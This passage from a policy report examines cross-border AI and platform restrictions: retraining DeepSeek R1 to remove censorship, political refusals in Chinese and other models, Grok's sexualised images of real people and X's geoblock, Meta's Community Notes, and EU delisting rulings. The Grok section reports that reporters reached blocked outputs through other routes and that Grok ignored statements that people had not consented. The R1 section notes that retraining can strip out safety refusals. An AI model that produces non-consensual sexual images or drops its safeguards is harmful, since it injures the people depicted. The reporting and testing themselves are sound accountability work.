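Suppose $s$ is 0.01 and Perplexity's training moved a parameter from 0.502 to 0.504. Both numbers round to 0.50, so compression erases the change. A move from 0.502 to 0.507 would survive, because 0.507 rounds to 0.51. If the retraining made mostly small changes, rounding could bring back much of the old behaviour.

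An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that its public service was running the compressed version, although the tests during development had used the full one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

### Refusing a restriction by retraining

Open weights give an operator abroad a strong local veto. Perplexity removed a restriction from R1 without the agreement of DeepSeek or the Chinese government. A customer who rents a model could not have done this. But few operators can use this veto themselves. Naseh and colleagues point out that retraining a model of R1's size costs more than academic groups can afford, and the same must be true of most clinics and small newspapers. They can choose between DeepSeek's version and one that a richer company has altered.

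The veto also covers only what the retrainer thinks to look for. Someone working from a list of 300 censored topics would not think to test the code that a model writes for a Tibetan customer. The retrainer also has to test the model in the form that people will use, which for operators with little money is often a compressed one. If Country B's clinics retrained the health chatbot to remove Country A's contraception rule, and then compressed it to run on cheaper computers, the rule could return without anyone noticing. The clinics would also have to repeat the work for every new version.

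The same power can remove restrictions that nearly everybody wants. Albergotti points out, in discussing the CTGT result, that if developers can easily strip out censorship, they can strip out other safeguards too. An operator who can train away a contraception rule can also train away a refusal to help with an attack on a computer network.

### Choices made for other home audiences

Some models from outside China also treat politics at home differently. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study from Ghent University in Belgium, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel about political figures. They asked each model about 2,371 figures in up to six languages, and collected 156,486 answers.

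Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates in Russian. DeepSeek V2.5, which preceded R1, and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Gemini's pattern came mostly from filters on Google's service, so unlike R1's, it would not be copied along with the model's weights.

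The group also counted silent omissions, where a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models had mentioned. Anthropic's Claude, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to omit the most. Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but had many omissions. The researchers call these results "not clear cut". All three models wrote shorter answers on average, and shorter answers leave out more. Most of the models were Western, so the method may also count a non-Western view of what matters as an omission. The evidence for a home bias is therefore stronger for refusals than for omissions.

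These findings cast doubt on the idea that removing R1's restrictions leaves a neutral model, though they don't show that the restrictions are harmless. Perplexity decided which topics to correct and which answers counted as factual. Naseh and colleagues used o3-mini-high, an American company's model, as their neutral standard for comparison.

Some of the corrections hold in every country, such as those about whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, which is a question of fact. But the political status Taiwan ought to have is a local value judgement. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan, and passed an answer only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament. A model that only reported that governments disagree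 about Taiwan's status might fail the test, and a developer who trained a model to pass it would spread Ko's position to other countries along with the facts.

### Current Chinese models

Most of the newer Chinese models still have restrictions. In July 2026, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts promoting various claims. All the Chinese models except Z.ai's GLM 5.2 fulfilled far fewer requests when the claim was factually grounded but critical of China than when it was comparable but harmless. The share fulfilled fell by 78 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 64 for Kimi K3 and 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A filter on the service run by Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of 200 prompts, so the drop might be smaller for someone who downloaded the model.

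The US government, which has an obvious interest in the results, has run similar tests. NIST, the American standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. Its AI centre, CAISI, reported in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as an updated R1's, but with only 7% in English.

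That result suggests that an operator abroad who works in English has less to worry about, but Ko's results suggest the opposite. DeepSeek's chat model passed five of Ko's ten questions in Chinese and one in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. Ko suspects that the developers deliberately aimed propaganda at English readers, but ten questions are far too few to show that.

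Chinese companies can also keep most of the restriction out of the weights. When Naseh and colleagues ran a downloaded copy of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. Alibaba censored the same model much more strictly on its own website, so people abroad could run a largely unrestricted copy while the company restricted its service at home.

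## Grok in 2026: an image restriction that differed by country

In January 2026 the social media platform X tried to limit part of a correction to particular countries. Its chatbot, Grok, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been making sexualised images of real people on request. X blocked some of these images for everyone and others only where they were illegal. It could do this because it ran the service itself, whereas DeepSeek's political restrictions reached other countries in the weights that people copied.

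*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj News, describes the case of Yukari, a 31-year-old woman who posted a photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw other users asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but pictures of her nearly naked were soon circulating on X.

*Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, in which Grok's account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found that more than half showed people in "minimal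 attire". Most of those people were women, and 2% appeared to be minors.

### From a paywall to a geoblock

On 5 January a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, called the output "illegal" and "disgusting", as Fortune (2026) reports. Three days later the Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok.

X's first fix, on 9 January, was to limit image generation and editing to paying subscribers, who are in theory easier to identify. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that this merely made the creation of unlawful images "a premium service". TechSpot reports that the limit stopped free users only when they made requests in public replies to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, by pressing on a picture in X's app, or in the separate Grok app.

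Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, on 10 and 11 January. The blocks were temporary, but they were a blunt form of local veto because they cut off the whole chatbot along with the images. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January.

Later that day X announced that users everywhere, including subscribers, could no longer use the Grok account to edit photos of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. It also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

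Editing starts from an existing photo, such as Yukari's, while generating can start from a written description alone. Generating from a description works best for people whose faces the model has already learned, most of whom are famous. On that reading, the worldwide measure mainly protected private individuals, and the geoblock mainly covered public figures. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also separates the two measures into altered and generated images. But X distinguished the two poorly, and The Record found it unclear which capability each measure removed. A user who uploads a photo and asks for a new picture of the same person could fall under either measure. The sentence about geoblocking named no countries, which left X to decide where such an image was illegal.

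### What still worked

Reporters from the Associated Press (*Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*), Gizmodo and Sherwood News soon tried the different ways of accessing Grok. The announcement did not cover all of these access methods.

| Way of reaching Grok | Editing stopped for everyone | Generation geoblocked where illegal | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|---|
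| The Grok account, which replies to public posts on X | Yes | Yes | It posted a woman in a bikini who did not appear to be a real person |
| Grok inside X, through its own tab or the "Edit image" button | Not mentioned | Yes | Free users could still edit and generate images |
| Grok's separate website and app | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Free users could still edit images, and the website produced Elon Musk in a bikini and was willing to take it off |

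Some of these findings show only that free users still had access to the tools despite the limit to subscribers, not that every route could still be used to undress people in images. The Musk image is stronger evidence because it depicted a real person and came from a product that the announcement left out. Anyone who was refused on X could go to Grok's own website instead.

The Associated Press also got images of people in bikinis using a free account in California, the day after the state's attorney general announced an investigation. This may have breached X's new rule, depending on whether the people were real and how X interpreted California law. Sherwood's reporter, who had no subscription, edited the bikini picture to make the woman "younger" and "17 years old". A rule about real people doesn't cover that request, since the woman seems to have been invented.

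Nine Reuters reporters then tested whether Grok took consent into account. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that the chatbot still made sexualized images after users warned that the people shown had not agreed. According to Android Headlines, the reporters uploaded photos of themselves with invented stories, some of which described the person as especially vulnerable. In the first round, in mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. X's measures depended on clothing, the product and the user's location, not on consent.

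### What regulators had decided by December 2026

Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had decided by early December whether X had broken the law over Grok.

Ofcom (2026) called the January measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok itself in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been blocked for them. The problem was largely unrelated to Grok, and X corrected it immediately. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making findings on it.

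Ofcom still has to decide whether X met its duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. It aimed to publish a further update before the end of 2026. If it finds grounds to believe that X failed, it must first issue provisional findings and let X respond. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

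The Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave an AI product out of its risk reports by treating it as a separate service, much as X's January announcement left out Grok's own website. The EU has also fined X €120 million, which X is challenging in court, but Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, explain that the fine concerned the platform's blue checkmarks, not these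 images.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some systems that make sexual images of real people. The ban, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images.

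A company may not offer a system in the EU if the system's purpose is to make such material. The ban also covers a general system like Grok if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company lacks adequate safeguards, which must include correcting reported misuse. The company must therefore fix such a system's behaviour to keep it legally on the EU market. The law leaves the method open, and its examples include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and restricting its use.

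Enforcement has barely begun. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification websites were still reachable in the EU on the day the ban began. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, just before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The Belgian minister responsible had supported the measure, known as the "Grok amendment".

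### When the victim and the user live in different countries

A geoblock lets a company apply different rules in different countries, which works well for some objections to sexual images. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia both said pornographic material was unacceptable. That objection would apply even if the person pictured had consented, and it concerns what people in those countries make and see, which a company can control by checking where its users are. Ofcom likewise noted in its January announcement, reprinted in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, that platforms can protect people in Britain without hiding content from users elsewhere.

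The same check works badly when the objection to an image is that it harms the person depicted. Suppose that Country A forbids sexualised images of real people made without their consent, and Country C has no such law. If a user in C asks Grok for a picture of a politician from A in her underwear, the geoblock allows it because the user is in C, even though A's law was meant to prevent such images. If a designer in A asks for a picture of a model from C who has agreed to advertise swimwear, the geoblock stops it, even though the image harms nobody.

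Hiding the first picture from viewers in A would help the politician only a little, because her relatives or colleagues abroad could still see it. Blocking Grok in A would not help her much either. Indonesia's block stopped people in Indonesia from using the chatbot, but it could not stop a user elsewhere from altering an Indonesian woman's photo. The Law Society of Ireland's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026) reports that the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre called X's restrictions "not enough". Geoblocking does not restrict people in other countries, which is a good reason to agree with the Centre about the images that X only geoblocked.

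X could not easily base the rule on where the person depicted lives. It would have to recognise each face and find out the person's home country, which would seriously invade their privacy. Consent is a better test because it does not depend on anyone's location. The EU's law uses this test, and under it tools intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and prove consent. But users can lie about consent, so relying on their word would achieve little.

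The geoblock also allows the practice wherever no law forbids it, but the lack of a law is weak evidence that people accept it. The EU had no specific ban on these tools until eleven months after its spokesman called their output disgusting. Britain's Online Safety Act still leaves out some chatbots. According to Katten, a chatbot is outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search several websites, and it cannot generate pornography. Those limits come from how the Act defines a service, so they are not a measure of British opinion. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, complained in January that people had to rely on platforms' reactive safeguards because there were no robust laws.

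The main argument against a worldwide rule is that it can also ban lawful images. A clothes shop may want to show customers how a swimsuit would look on them, and a cartoonist may want to draw a president in one. A ban on all revealing images of real people would produce false refusals in both cases. The EU's law has exceptions meant to avoid this. It allows images made with consent, including medical ones, and exempts cartoonish pictures and art that does not realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts.

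The dispute concerns a fairly narrow group of images. Few people would defend sexual images of children, or realistic nudes of identifiable adults who have not agreed to them, so a worldwide ban on those would restrict very little lawful expression. Images of adults in bikinis or underwear are harder cases. The EU's ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so many of the images that caused the scandal, perhaps including Yukari's, fall outside it. Other laws may still forbid them, but if X treated the new ban as its only guide to what is illegal in the EU, its geoblock would let many of them through.

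For a private person's photo, refusing in every country is the better default. Someone who wants a swimsuit picture of herself can take one, but a woman whose photo a stranger alters may never learn which country the stranger was in. Political satire is closer to a local value judgement, so a limit by country is easier to defend, although a sexualised picture of a woman in politics is often simply abuse. X's two measures roughly followed this division between private people and public figures, but the announcement applied the worldwide measure only to the Grok account.

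## Community Notes: Meta's American system and the countries it might leave out

With Grok, X decided for itself in which countries an image was illegal, whereas Meta asked for advice before taking its American system, Community Notes, abroad. Community Notes lets users add short explanations to misleading posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and an algorithm based on X's decides which explanations everyone else sees. In November 2025 Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation, agreed to advise on which countries to leave out.

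### What Meta changed in the United States

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate-speech rules and announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with Community Notes. Under the old programme, partner organisations such as news agencies researched claims and rated posts. Meta labelled the posts they rated false and could show them to fewer people. A community note doesn't affect a post's reach or lead to a penalty for its author. But contributors can add notes to opinions and to politicians' posts, which fact-checkers were not allowed to rate.

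Meta defended the change on free expression grounds. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) calls it a concession to the Trump administration. Either way, the reasons were largely American, although Meta planned from early on to introduce the notes worldwide.

Meta's status page *Community Notes* says contributors must be over 18, have an account in good standing that is more than six months old, and have a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. They write notes of up to 500 characters with a link to a source, and rate each other's notes as helpful or not helpful. A contributor's ratings count only after the first ten.

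Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that Meta published about 900 notes in the system's first six months. By September 2026 it had published more than 50,000, from 1.4 million contributors. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares this with the 49 million pieces of content in the EU that carried a fact-checking label in 2025. Much of the gap is probably because Meta's software automatically labels copies of a debunked post, whereas contributors have to agree before a note goes on a near-identical post.

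Meta told Mantzarlis that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under fact-checking. But the notes seem to cover different claims. Mantzarlis looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X.

### How the algorithm chooses a note

A simple majority vote would let the larger political side publish notes against the smaller one. The algorithm therefore looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. X publishes its code and a guide to it. In the basic version, the algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

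$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The general average is $\mu$. The rater term, $i_u$, is higher for people who rate most notes generously. The positions of the rater and the note on a single axis are $f_u$ and $f_n$, and their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side. The note term, $i_n$, measures the support that the other terms don't explain.

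Nobody tells the algorithm what the axis means. It finds all these numbers together, by minimising

$$\sum_{(u,n)} \Big[(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + \lambda_i\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2) + \lambda_f\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)\Big]$$

The sum covers every rating given, $r_{un}$. The settings $\lambda_i = 0.15$ and $\lambda_f = 0.03$ penalise large values. Because the penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on $f_n$, the algorithm attributes as much of the ratings as it can to people taking sides, and only the rest to the note itself.

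Under the basic rule, X publishes a note when $i_n$ reaches 0.40. X has added checks over time, so a note can reach 0.40 and still not appear.

### A note that a minority rejects

Imagine a country with two parties and an ethnic minority whose members vote for both. A hundred people rate each note, 50 from each party, and each group of 50 includes five members of the minority. Most past disagreements followed party lines, so the algorithm has placed one party's supporters at −1 and the other's at +1. Let $\mu$ be 0.4 and every rater term be zero.

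All 50 supporters of one party rate a note criticising a minister as helpful, and all 50 supporters of the other rate it as unhelpful, so its average rating is 0.5, which is 0.1 above $\mu$. The penalty reduces that to $i_n = 0.1/1.15 \approx 0.09$, which is too low for the note to appear. The axis explains nearly all the remaining variation in the note's ratings.

Another note, attached to a video of the minority's festival, wrongly claims that the festival spreads disease. The 90 raters from the majority call it helpful and the ten from the minority call it unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.9, so

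$$i_n = \frac{0.9 - 0.4}{1.15} \approx 0.43$$

Both parties rated the note the same way, so $f_n$ is zero. The note passes the threshold and appears under the video. The algorithm predicts a rating of about 0.83 from everyone, including the ten people who gave it 0, and treats their objection as random error.

If a second axis placed the majority at +1 and the minority at −1, with the same penalties, $i_n$ would fall to about 0.09, the same as for the partisan note. With one axis, the false note passes as long as the minority supplies no more than 14% of the ratings. A minority that makes up 20% of the population would therefore block the note if its members rated notes as often as everyone else, but not if poor internet access cut their share of the ratings to 10%.

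The algorithm may also learn an axis that has little to do with politics. An expert told the Board that contributors might divide mainly over memes or a football star, even in a country with a clear split between liberals and conservatives. The algorithm would then count agreement between the player's fans and critics as agreement across the divide. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once X's model has accounted for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence over its estimate of a note's quality, so a minority gains no extra influence from expertise.

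Meta built its version from X's open code but has not published its threshold, the number of ratings a note needs, or the number of axes. Meta says it combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus", and that the algorithm is too complex to give exact numbers. It judges differences in viewpoint only from past ratings, not from likes or follows. Experts told the Board that nothing technical prevents the algorithm from using several axes, but Meta gave no sign that it does.

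One known difference between X's and Meta's systems is whether AI programs can submit notes. Mündges cites a finding that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Meta told the Board that it doesn't plan to allow AI contributors, though people may use AI to help write notes.

### Seven reasons to leave a country out

Meta asked the Oversight Board which features of a country should count against expansion, and how to weigh them in a way that Meta could apply on a large scale. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, which the Board published on 26 March 2026, recommends seven factors. It neither endorses nor opposes expansion, and it names no country that Meta should leave out.

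| Factor | The Board's advice | Suggested source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | Leave the country out at first, until Meta can show that it protects contributors | Freedom House, V-Dem and press freedom rankings |
| Elections | Do not introduce notes before or during a major election if the risks are significant and the safeguards insufficient | Election calendars and integrity rankings |
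| Disinformation networks | Leave out at first countries where large networks have been based | Meta's own reports on networks it has removed |
| Crisis or long conflict | Do not introduce notes | ACLED, which records political violence |
| Language | Delay until the system works in the languages people use | None named |
| Divisions that do not fit one axis | Use extreme caution, and start in places similar to those already tested | V-Dem's data on polarisation, and local experts |
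| Internet access | Leave out countries with persistent obstacles | Freedom House's internet rankings |

The Board had little American data. Meta gave it a few general figures in confidence, including the number of contributors, the number of notes written and published, and the average time to consensus. The Board therefore relied mostly on research about X, and warned that the findings might not apply to Meta's platforms, which differ from X in size, users and how posts spread.

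Delay matters most in elections and conflicts, and the evidence about it is fairly strong. Research cited by the Board found that notes on X appeared on average 65.7 hours after the post, while another study found an average of 26 hours. Jahangir gives 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Even a 15-hour delay is too long when the false report is about a polling station on election day.

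Only about 8% of the notes proposed on X appeared, and Meta reported about 6% in September 2025. During the 2024 Southport riots in Britain, five prominent accounts that spread false information on X drew more than 430 million views, and only one of their 1,060 posts received a note. Britain is a rich democracy with many English-speaking contributors, so notes might well work less well in a country at war. Meta told the Board that it had no provisions for adapting or suspending the feature in a crisis.

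There is also direct evidence that organised groups can suppress notes. The Board cites research on X in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could keep a chosen helpful note from appearing. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a campaign in which an account called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. On Meta's platforms, a published note can also disappear if ratings change during its first two weeks. Meta says it has found no coordinated abuse so far.

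In assessing the risk of repression, the Board relies more on reasoning than on data. A government that obtained a record of who wrote or rated which notes could learn people's political opinions. Meta says it stores contributors' accounts separately from their ordinary profiles, but it did not give the Board enough technical detail to judge whether this would protect them. The Board wants Meta to have people attack the system to find its weaknesses, and to set a clear policy on police requests for data.

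People who commented on the Board's plans gave evidence that X's contributors are far less likely to rate notes written in languages other than English, so fewer of those notes appear. Meta's system works in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. The Board adds that a translated "helpful" button may mean something slightly different to the people who press it, which would change the information their ratings give the algorithm.

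The problem in the festival example has the least evidence behind it. A group of South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence that majorities in India, where religion, caste, language and politics overlap, have used notes on X in harmful ways. The Board accepts that it can't tell how common this is, but considers the risk plausible enough for Meta to investigate. It cites no study showing that poor internet access distorts the results. The arithmetic of the example still supports the concern, because people who can't get online can't rate a note about themselves.

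### How the Board would weigh the factors

The Board's main rule is to give more weight to harm that notes could cause than to harm they might fail to prevent. The system causes harm if the police identify a contributor, whereas a correct note that arrives too late fails to prevent harm the post would have caused anyway. Elections can involve both kinds of harm, since contributors may publish a misleading note about voting or take too long to correct a false post.

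The Board says Meta should not introduce notes where the notes themselves are likely to cause harm, until Meta has shown that it can control the risk. It applies this to repression, conflict and some elections. Where the concern is language, or divisions that don't fit one axis, it recommends delay or testing.

This is sensible, but it is less than Meta asked for. The Board set no scores or cut-off points, and said that one severe factor or several milder ones could justify leaving a country out. Two careful people could apply that advice to the same country and reach different conclusions. To address this, the Board asks Meta to report its criteria every six months during the initial expansion, with evidence of how it applied them to each country. Those reports would go to the Board, so people in those countries might not see them.

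Meta's request had suggested some factors, including low digital literacy and whether contributors in a country disagree in the way the algorithm needs. The Board did not make digital literacy a separate factor. It also changed the question about disagreement to whether the two sides the algorithm finds are the ones that matter in that country, because an algorithm can find two sides in almost any set of ratings.

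### Meta's reply and the test in Latin America

Meta replied in *Community Notes PAO*, its page about the policy advisory opinion, which it updated on 5 June 2026. It said that it was "implementing in part" the Board's recommendation and promised to update the Board on "any criteria we consider", which "may" include a risk matrix. It acknowledged the Board's advice not to expand Community Notes to a country until it has adequately reduced the direct risks there, but added, as the Board had, that this advice might not be absolute. Meta did not commit to reporting every six months or say which countries it would leave out.

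On 9 September 2026 Meta announced tests in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Nicaragua and Venezuela. People there can sign up as contributors, but Meta will not show any notes to the public during the test, and fact-checking continues. Meta said it would consider publishing notes and moving away from fact-checking in those countries once it was confident that the system worked well, but it gave no date. At the time, the United States was still the only country with a full launch.

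The next day, the Board's co-chairs welcomed Meta's decision to test first, but said that the risk factors "certainly exist" in some of the 16 countries (Oversight Board, 2026). They had not yet received Meta's first report on its criteria. They also wanted Meta to release data on the American programme before expanding.

A hidden test is a good way to study several of the risks, because an unpublished note can't mislead voters or turn people against a minority, and Meta can still see whether contributors who usually disagree ever agree. But contributors are still at risk, because Meta starts collecting their data when they sign up. Freedom House, whose rankings the Board recommends, has rated Nicaragua and Venezuela "Not Free" for years. If the Board's advice on repression applies to any country in the test, it applies to these two, and Meta should have met the privacy conditions before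 inviting people there to take part.

The test could also miss the festival problem. Meta told the Board that its algorithm has no data on contributors' political views. Meta also cannot tell from ratings alone which contributors belong to an ethnic minority. It would have to ask local experts or survey contributors to find out whom the notes offend. Meta supports Spanish, but not Guaraní, which many people in Paraguay speak, or the Mayan languages that many people in Guatemala speak.

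Mündges criticises Meta for not saying what would count as success. Without a standard, Meta could call almost any result a success. It has set no target for how quickly notes should appear or how many viral falsehoods they should cover, and it has not said what result would lead it to keep fact-checking in any of the 16 countries.

### Who can refuse

The arrangement is a weak local veto because the Board only advises, Meta decides, and the people in the countries concerned have no vote. Meta does often follow the Board. Jahangir reports that by December 2025 it had committed to carrying out or exploring 80% of the Board's 326 recommendations. But Meta does not have to follow the Board here, and "exploring" a recommendation is a modest promise. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* mentions reports that Meta has considered ending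 the Board's funding by 2028.

People outside the United States could comment on the plans, but few did. The Board received 23 eligible written comments, eight of them from the United States and Canada. Three came from Latin America and the Caribbean, where Meta went first, and none from sub-Saharan Africa. The Board also held two discussions with about 30 people, including some from Africa.

Latin American organisations made their opposition clear before and after the announcement. Derechos Digitales' *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025) describes the failings of notes on X and points out that Meta, not the fact-checkers, decided whether to remove posts. Loupia's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (2026) reports that LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, asked Meta not to turn the test into a replacement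 for fact-checking. Fact-checkers that work with Meta have a financial interest in the outcome, which is a reason to examine their evidence carefully but not to exclude them. One of their figures, an average delay of 14 days before a note appears on X, is far higher than the other estimates.

Giving each country's government a veto would not solve the problem, because in a repressive country the government is what contributors most need protection from. Such a government might refuse notes because they could contradict its ministers, or welcome them because its supporters could control the ratings. A panel of local journalists, election monitors and minority groups would be a better judge, if its members could speak safely and Meta agreed in advance to follow its decision.

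The EU has more power over Meta than most countries do. Facebook and Instagram have signed its code of conduct on disinformation, which has been part of the system for enforcing the Digital Services Act since July 2025, and their compliance is audited every year. European fact-checkers argue that notes would reduce risk less effectively than the programme they would replace. But companies choose which commitments to make under the code, and Meta has said that it will review its own in light of Community Notes.

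Users have some small powers. They can decline to contribute, and if enough did, Meta would have too few ratings to publish any notes. Someone whose post gets a note can't remove it but can ask for other contributors to review it. Users abroad can do this too, because American contributors can write notes on any public post that is visible in the United States. A Kenyan's post may therefore carry a note that only Americans can see.

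The reverse is more troubling, because when contributors correct an American post, readers in Kenya see it without the note. Mündges adds that Meta discourages fact-checkers in other countries from labelling posts by foreign publishers, so the post might go uncorrected for those readers.

### What a country loses by being left out

Leaving a country out protects people there from bad notes but also deprives them of useful information. The Board recognises that notes can add information without removing anyone's post, and cites research in which misleading posts spread less once notes were attached. Notes could be especially useful where the government controls the press, because contributors can respond to politicians anonymously. The Board refers to a comment from Cubalex, a Cuban rights group, when it discusses how people in repressive countries might use notes to challenge the official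 account. Cuba is not one of the 16 test countries, and Meta gives no reason on its status page.

Several of the seven factors describe places where people already have little reliable information. Excluding all of these places from Community Notes could leave the worst-informed users with the least help. Users in an excluded country with active fact-checkers would keep a service that covers many claims the notes miss, but where there are no fact-checkers, exclusion may leave users with neither. The Board says Meta should consider whether a country has fact-checkers, but does not include this among its seven factors.

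The benefit is also smaller if notes replace fact-checking instead of adding to it. Contributors on X often cite fact-checkers, and one study the Board mentions found that fact-checking organisations were the third most used source worldwide. If Meta stops paying those organisations in Latin America, contributors may have less to link to.

Meta nevertheless plans to start publishing notes and phase out fact-checking in the test countries as part of the same launch. Most objections from Latin America are to the loss of fact-checking. If Meta let each country have notes and keep its fact-checkers, far fewer people would have reason to refuse notes, and the main reason to leave a country out would be to protect contributors and minorities from harm.

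## European and American content rules applied worldwide

Meta asked for advice before taking Community Notes abroad, but platforms' rules about what people may post usually take effect in every country at once. AI systems do much of the enforcement. In an internal document from 2023, later published by the US House Judiciary Committee (2026), a TikTok employee noted that software moderated more than 99% of comments. When a platform rewrites a rule after a complaint in Brussels or Washington, its software therefore starts to hide or allow different posts in Nairobi too.

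### How far a European order can reach

EU law lets people ask a search engine to stop listing certain links in searches for their name, though the pages stay online. In May 2015 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, told Google to remove links from every version of its search engine worldwide whenever it granted such a request. Google removed them only from its versions for EU countries, so someone in Paris could still find the links by switching to another country's version.

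Google then offered a geoblock, which would hide the links from anyone searching from the complainant's home country, whichever version of the search engine they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined the company €100,000 in March 2016.

In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the EU's lawmakers had not required worldwide removal, though it said they could. It agreed with the CNIL that a search made outside the EU can seriously affect a person inside it, and that only worldwide removal would protect that person fully.

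The Court noted that many countries do not recognise this right, or treat it differently. Privacy also has to be balanced against the public's interest in information, and that balance "is likely to vary significantly around the world". The EU's lawmakers had struck a balance only for the EU. When the public interest differs between France and Poland, their data protection authorities have a procedure for reaching a joint decision, but they had no such procedure for the effects of a removal outside the EU.

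Google therefore had to remove links for users throughout the EU, but not elsewhere. It had to prevent people in the EU from finding the links by searching for the name, or at least "seriously discourage" them. This standard is sensible because a few determined people will always get round a geoblock.

The judgment also left national authorities free to order removal worldwide, because EU law neither required nor forbade it. They could weigh privacy against freedom of information by their own standards. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's main argument, that the right balance varies around the world. If it does, a French authority is poorly placed to strike it for Kenya. The question went no further in this case because France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in March 2020.

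Nine days after the Google judgment, the same court decided *Case C-18/18 Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019). Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, wanted Facebook to remove a user's comment that damaged her reputation, and any identical or equivalent ones. According to European Sources Online's *Case C-18/18*, the Court held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering such comments removed worldwide. The order must stay within the relevant international law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) left it to member states to take that law into account.

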